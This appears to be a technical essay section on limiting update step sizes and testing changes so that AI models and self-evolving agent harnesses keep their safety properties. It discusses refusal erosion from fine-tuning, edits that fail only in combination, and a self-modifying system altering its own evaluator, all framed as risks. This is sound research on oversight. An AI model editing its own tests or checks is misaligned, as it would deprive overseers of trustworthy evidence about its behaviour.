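The case for small steps depends on whether a test can detect the harm that one step does. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and each update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. After 50 updates it refuses 94%. If the developer tests each version on 500 requests, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference between successive versions by about 0.6 points, which hides the drop from any single update. The same test would clearly have detected one large update that lowered the rate from 99% to 94%.

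To detect a 0.1-point drop reliably, the developer would need about 80,000 requests per version. In general, if a change's harm is spread evenly across it, splitting the change into ten pieces makes each piece's harm a tenth as large, and detecting that takes about 100 times as many requests per version. Testing ten versions instead of one brings the total to about 1,000 times as many requests.

Comparing each version with the original instead of its predecessor takes far fewer test requests. In this example, 500 would be enough to detect the decline after about 17 updates, when the refusal rate had fallen to 97.3%.

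## What limits on step size would follow

A developer could adopt several rules based on the arguments for caution. Some limit the size of a single change, while others allow a change of any size but require undoing it if it fails a test.

### A limit from Fisher's formula

In Fisher's model, at least 31% of random changes help if the standardised step is 0.5 or less. This means keeping the step size r at or below z/√n, where z is the distance from the optimum and n is the number of traits. For a system with 100 traits at distance 1 from its optimum, the limit is 0.1. If a perfect filter keeps only the improvements, steps at this limit make progress at 98% of the maximum rate.

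Nobody has measured z or n for an AI system. If n could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, the limit could range from 32% to 1% of the distance to the optimum. The limit also shrinks as the system improves. For a property that is already perfect, z is zero and the rule forbids any change.

A limit on average damage suits such a property better. If a fraction f of a random step's squared length falls on the safety traits, k steps of length r raise those traits' squared distance from their optimum by kfr² on average. A developer who can accept a total rise of D should therefore keep each step below √(D/(kf)). With f at 5% and D at 0.008, this allows one step of 0.4, ten of 0.13 or a hundred of 0.04. The developer would have to estimate only f, but the rule assumes that steps point in random directions, so training that pushes steadily against a safety property would do more damage than the rule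 allows.

### A fixed radius around the original model

A developer could instead measure a model's safety basin and keep the weights within a fixed distance of where they started. Chen and colleagues proved the bound Lε on the safety loss within that distance, and they point out that the method needs no safety data. The method also limits slow drift, because every later version must stay within the same distance of the original.

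The main objection to a limit on step length is that it does not stop a short step in a bad direction. Qwen2.5-7B tolerates random steps about 125 long, but a limit of 125 would be more than 1,700 times the length of the update from a short training run that broke the model's refusals. Chen and colleagues, who measured the model's basin, report that this training quickly taught it to begin its replies with "Sure, here is".

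The developer could base the radius on the narrowest known direction, but by Yang and colleagues' measurements of Llama-2, even an update in the safest direction could then go only a thirteenth as far. An untried direction could also be narrower still. A radius therefore protects reasonably well against random damage but poorly against harmful training data, which the developer has to catch by checking the data or testing the result.

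### A limit on KL divergence

A better measure of distance would count a short step as large if it changes behaviour a lot. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms share a structure that trades improvement against a penalty for distance moved. Without momentum and noise, the resulting step is Mf, where f is the slope of performance and M rescales the directions, typically allowing longer steps where curvature is low. In natural selection, M describes the variation in the population, so the population can't move in a direction in which its members don't differ.

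KL divergence is one such measure of distance. In the earlier model with two weights, a KL limit of 0.001 would let the harmless weight b fall by about 4.2 but the sensitive weight a by only 0.042.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used KL divergence to limit steps in reinforcement learning. Their method, known as TRPO, changes a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Let η be the total reward that a policy can expect, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s. A simple estimate of the new policy's reward is

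L(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A(s, a),

where π(a|s) is the new policy's probability of choosing a, and ρ(s) is how often the old policy visits s, with later visits counting for less. The estimate is imperfect because the new policy will visit different states. Schulman and colleagues proved that

η(new) ≥ L(new) − C × KLmax, with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the size of the largest advantage and KLmax is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state.

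In the proof, the two policies run side by side and choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in every state. L accounts for the first time they disagree, so it is wrong only if they disagree at least twice. The error is therefore proportional to α², which is at most KLmax. If each update maximises the right-hand side of the bound, performance can never fall, because the right-hand side equals η(old) when the policy is unchanged.

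The guarantee requires tiny steps. If ε is 1 and γ is 0.99, C is 39,600, and an update with an estimated gain of 1 is guaranteed to help only if KLmax is below about 0.000025. Schulman and colleagues wrote that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps", so they limited the average KL divergence to 0.01 instead. This gave up the guarantee, but simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit never got the hopping and walking robots to move forward. On a simple pole-balancing task, limiting the maximum divergence made learning somewhat slower than limiting the average.

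### Trust regions for language models

A language model's reply is a long chain of actions, one per token, which makes the guarantee much weaker. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a reply of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. If the maximum reward is 1, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. They derive better bounds, but the best one that uses only KL divergence still allows an error of 8.2 here. To bring that error below 1, the limit per token would have to be about 67 times stricter.

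Li and colleagues also prove that a limit on average divergence can't limit the worst case. Suppose an update lowers a model's chance of refusing from 99% to 40%, but only on one prompt in 10,000. The divergence on that prompt is 0.86, but the average is 0.000086, less than a hundredth of TRPO's limit. They therefore discard any reply in which the divergence at a single token exceeds the limit, so that the model doesn't learn from it. This can catch only changes that show up in the sampled replies.

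Most training now uses rules that need less computation. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, as heuristic approximations of TRPO. Both compare the old and new probabilities of each token the model wrote, and stop rewarding further change once the ratio moves too far from 1. This ratio can be a poor measure of the size of a change. With a permitted ratio of 0.8 to 1.2, a token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% exceeds the limit, but one that rises from 80% to 95% does not.

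Mao and colleagues set tighter limits for early tokens, because the rest of the reply depends on them, and also limit the divergence accumulated so far. Their method improved scores on competition mathematics. Like TRPO's bound, though, it protects only the reward being trained, and an update can raise that reward while making the model less honest.

These limits also reset with every batch of replies. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so ten updates of 0.001 each add up to a divergence from the original model of about 0.01 if their directions are random, and about 0.1 if they all point the same way. A developer would need a second limit on total divergence from the original. Bach and colleagues tried penalising KL divergence during training, but this did little to preserve refusals.

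### Shrinking the step when too few changes succeed

Rechenberg's one-fifth rule shortens the steps as a system improves, without anyone measuring the distance to the optimum. For an AI system, the developer would measure the share of proposed changes that pass a test. That share is a noisy guide at first, since with 50 trials and a true success rate of 20%, its standard error is about 6 percentage points.

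The rule does not guarantee safety and could even make matters worse. If the test covers only mathematics, a run of successes will lengthen the steps, and in Fisher's model the average harm to untested properties grows with the square of step length. A cautious developer could use the rule to shorten steps but never to lengthen them, though progress would be slower. If refusals are already perfect, no change can improve them, so "success" would have to mean a gain on the task with no detectable loss of safety.

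A low success rate can have causes other than large steps. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that edit their own *harness*, the software and instructions around a language model. They distinguish two reasons why progress may stall. The agent may rarely propose a good edit, or the test may be too small to confirm the good ones. Smaller steps may not help with the first problem, and they worsen the second if their gains are smaller. Trying more candidates can help when good edits are rare. If 5% of proposals are good, a batch of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one good edit.

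In Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, the step limit shrinks on a fixed schedule instead. It caps the number of separate edits in one proposal, starting at a maximum b₁ and falling to a minimum b₀ over T rounds. In round t, the cap is

b₀ + ½(b₁ − b₀)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

converted to a whole number. If b₁ is 5 and b₀ is 1, the cap is 3 halfway through. Early proposals can combine several changes that work only together, while later ones contain so few that it is easier to tell which one caused a gain.

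Xia and colleagues combined this limit with several other constraints. Their method raised an agent's score by 6.0 points on the coding tasks used for selection and by 1.8 points on a coding benchmark that the method had never used. These are gains in ability. The schedule would shrink the steps in the same way whether or not the edits were harming safety.

### Testing every step and going back

The most direct rule is to test the system after every change and return to the last good version if it fails. Suppose each step does damage with probability p and the test misses damage with probability m. The chance of keeping some damage after k steps is

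1 − (1 − pm)ᵏ.

The table compares a hundred small steps with ten large ones. The last column assumes that a damaging small step does 1 unit of harm and a damaging large step does 10.

| Plan | p | m | Chance of keeping some damage | Expected harm kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 small steps | 0.02 | 0.10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 10 large steps, equally hard to test | 0.30 | 0.10 | 26% | 3.0 |
| 10 large steps, damage easier to see | 0.30 | 0.02 | 6% | 0.6 |

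If the test is equally good at both sizes, the small steps are safer. But if it misses less than about 6.6% of large damage, the ten large steps are less likely to leave any damage behind. The best step size therefore depends on the test as well as the change. The large steps in the last row are less likely to leave damage, but they leave three times as much harm on average because each failure is worse. The developer should focus on the chance of damage if any damage would be a disaster, but average harm matters more if harms add up.

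Large damage can be much easier to detect than small damage. Suppose the original model never fails a certain kind of test, so one failure is enough to reject a new version. A test of 500 prompts misses 10% of changes that make the model fail 0.46% of the time, but only 2% of changes that make it fail 0.78% of the time. If a large step raised the failure rate to 4.6%, the test would almost never miss it.

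The formula assumes that damage missed once stays missed. If misses are due to an unlucky choice of prompts, the developer can test each new version on fresh ones, which may reveal damage that earlier tests missed. After a hundred small steps, the chance that undetected damage remains would then be about 0.2%, provided the developer keeps older versions and can go back to one from before the damage. Fresh prompts of the same kind don't help if the test can't detect that type of damage.

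Small steps need a hundred tests here instead of ten, which leads to more false alarms. But large steps waste more work, because nearly three in ten fail and have to be undone.

The developer's choice of baseline also matters. If the developer accepts any version that scores within one point of its predecessor, the system can lose ten points in ten rounds, even though each loss looks small. Xia and colleagues prevent this by requiring each candidate to score within the margin of noise of the best score so far. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a method that changes one component of the harness at a time and tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, which makes causes easier to trace. The method also stores what it needs to undo each accepted edit.

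### Edits that fail together

Testing edits one at a time can miss damage that appears only when edits are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two edits. One adds Bob to a group that is allowed to use an agent's bank accounts, and the other gives the agent access to a bank account. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they let Bob use the account.

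One study found another case of epistasis, among edits that were safe and useful separately. On one benchmark, 22 of 157 pairs caused a safety failure together, and on another, only 19 of 1,243 did. In 18 sets of three edits, each edit and each pair was safe, but all three together were not.

Testing the whole current system would catch such a failure only if the test used all the edits involved. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With three kinds of component and 10 stored items of each kind, there are 1,300 combinations of items from different components, and with 20 there are 9,200. Zhang and colleagues instead monitor the agent while it works and check a combination just before the agent acts on it. They checked between 20% and 34% of actions, which reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27%.

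### Requiring statistical evidence

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes how current agents replace the Gödel machine's proof with the simple rule of keeping whichever version scores higher. On a small test, the higher score is often luck. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) had a separate language model propose edits to small language models' instructions and scored each edit on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the simple rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points.

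PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. It compares the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores any that both solve or both fail. The new version starts with a stake of 1, which grows by half each time only the new version is right and halves each time only the old one is. PACE accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to get there, while an even mixture of wins and losses shrinks the stake.

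PACE accepted almost none of the useless edits, but it sometimes rejects or delays good ones. In a test with a real gain of about 18 points available, PACE gained 14 points, while the simple rule gained 18 but also accepted harmful edits. The 5% limit applies to each edit separately, so PACE could still accept about five out of a hundred useless edits.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one mistake over the system's whole history. The method divides a total error budget δ among the tests, for example by giving test k a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ at 5%, the error limit is 2.5% for the first test and 0.045% for the tenth, so in PACE's betting game the first edit would need ten wins in a row and the tenth would need 19. If the tests are valid and the goal stays fixed, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change truly improves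 performance on that goal.

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation. With a quick test on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took 8.9 times as many comparisons. A fixed 5% limit on each test did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. On a stricter version of the task, even the quick test made no mistakes, so the extra evidence didn't help.

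The budget can also further slow progress that is already slow. In another simulation, a change with a modest real benefit had a 29% chance of passing a test with a 5% error limit, but less than a 5% chance when it was the tenth change tested under the budget. Small steps tend to bring small gains, so a strict rule like this can favour larger steps.

Wu and colleagues also applied the method to training an image-recognition network. The method accepted a version trained further at a tenth of the original learning rate, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. The next candidate, trained at a tenth of that rate again, looked 0.4 points better during development, but the method rejected it because 25,000 further comparisons showed no gain.

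### Tests for safety as well as improvement

When a safety property is already good, changes need to be tested to show that they do no harm, and such a test has to allow a small margin for error. These margins can add up over many updates. Wu and colleagues cite work on the same problem in medical software, where statisticians call it "bio-creep". Comparing each update with the original version avoids it.

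Cai and colleagues combine both kinds of test. An edit must bring a large enough gain on tasks the agent had failed, and its average change on tasks the agent had done well must stay below a limit, which is a step limit measured in behaviour. If the agent fails 20% of tasks and the limit is 0.02, the gain from the failed tasks must add more than 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 to the overall score, plus an allowance for measurement error. The rule then guarantees a better overall score with high probability, but it eventually blocks all progress. With a failure rate of 5%, the same limit and a measurement error of 0.03, no further edit can pass once the agent's score reaches about 95%. Cai and colleagues propose raising this ceiling by counting only losses on the successful tasks, instead of changes in either direction.

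More efficient methods can reduce the amount of testing needed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, compare several edits against the same parent at once, reuse scores from earlier rounds and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Their method can require an edit to improve performance on some tasks and reduce it by no more than a set amount on others. In six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own instructions, the method needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee doesn't cover behaviour that the chosen tasks don't test.

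All these rules fail if the system can change the test. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget where the system cannot edit them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends the same protection for safeguards in general, and a review of new code before use. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, goes further by freezing the language model and allowing changes only to the harness and a small added component. Under this restriction, one model's score on 52 programming tasks still rose from 24 to 28 and another's from 29 to 34. The restriction limits what the agent can learn, because its acceptance tests can only choose among behaviours the frozen model already produces. Some of those behaviours may be harmful, so the restriction does not guarantee safety.
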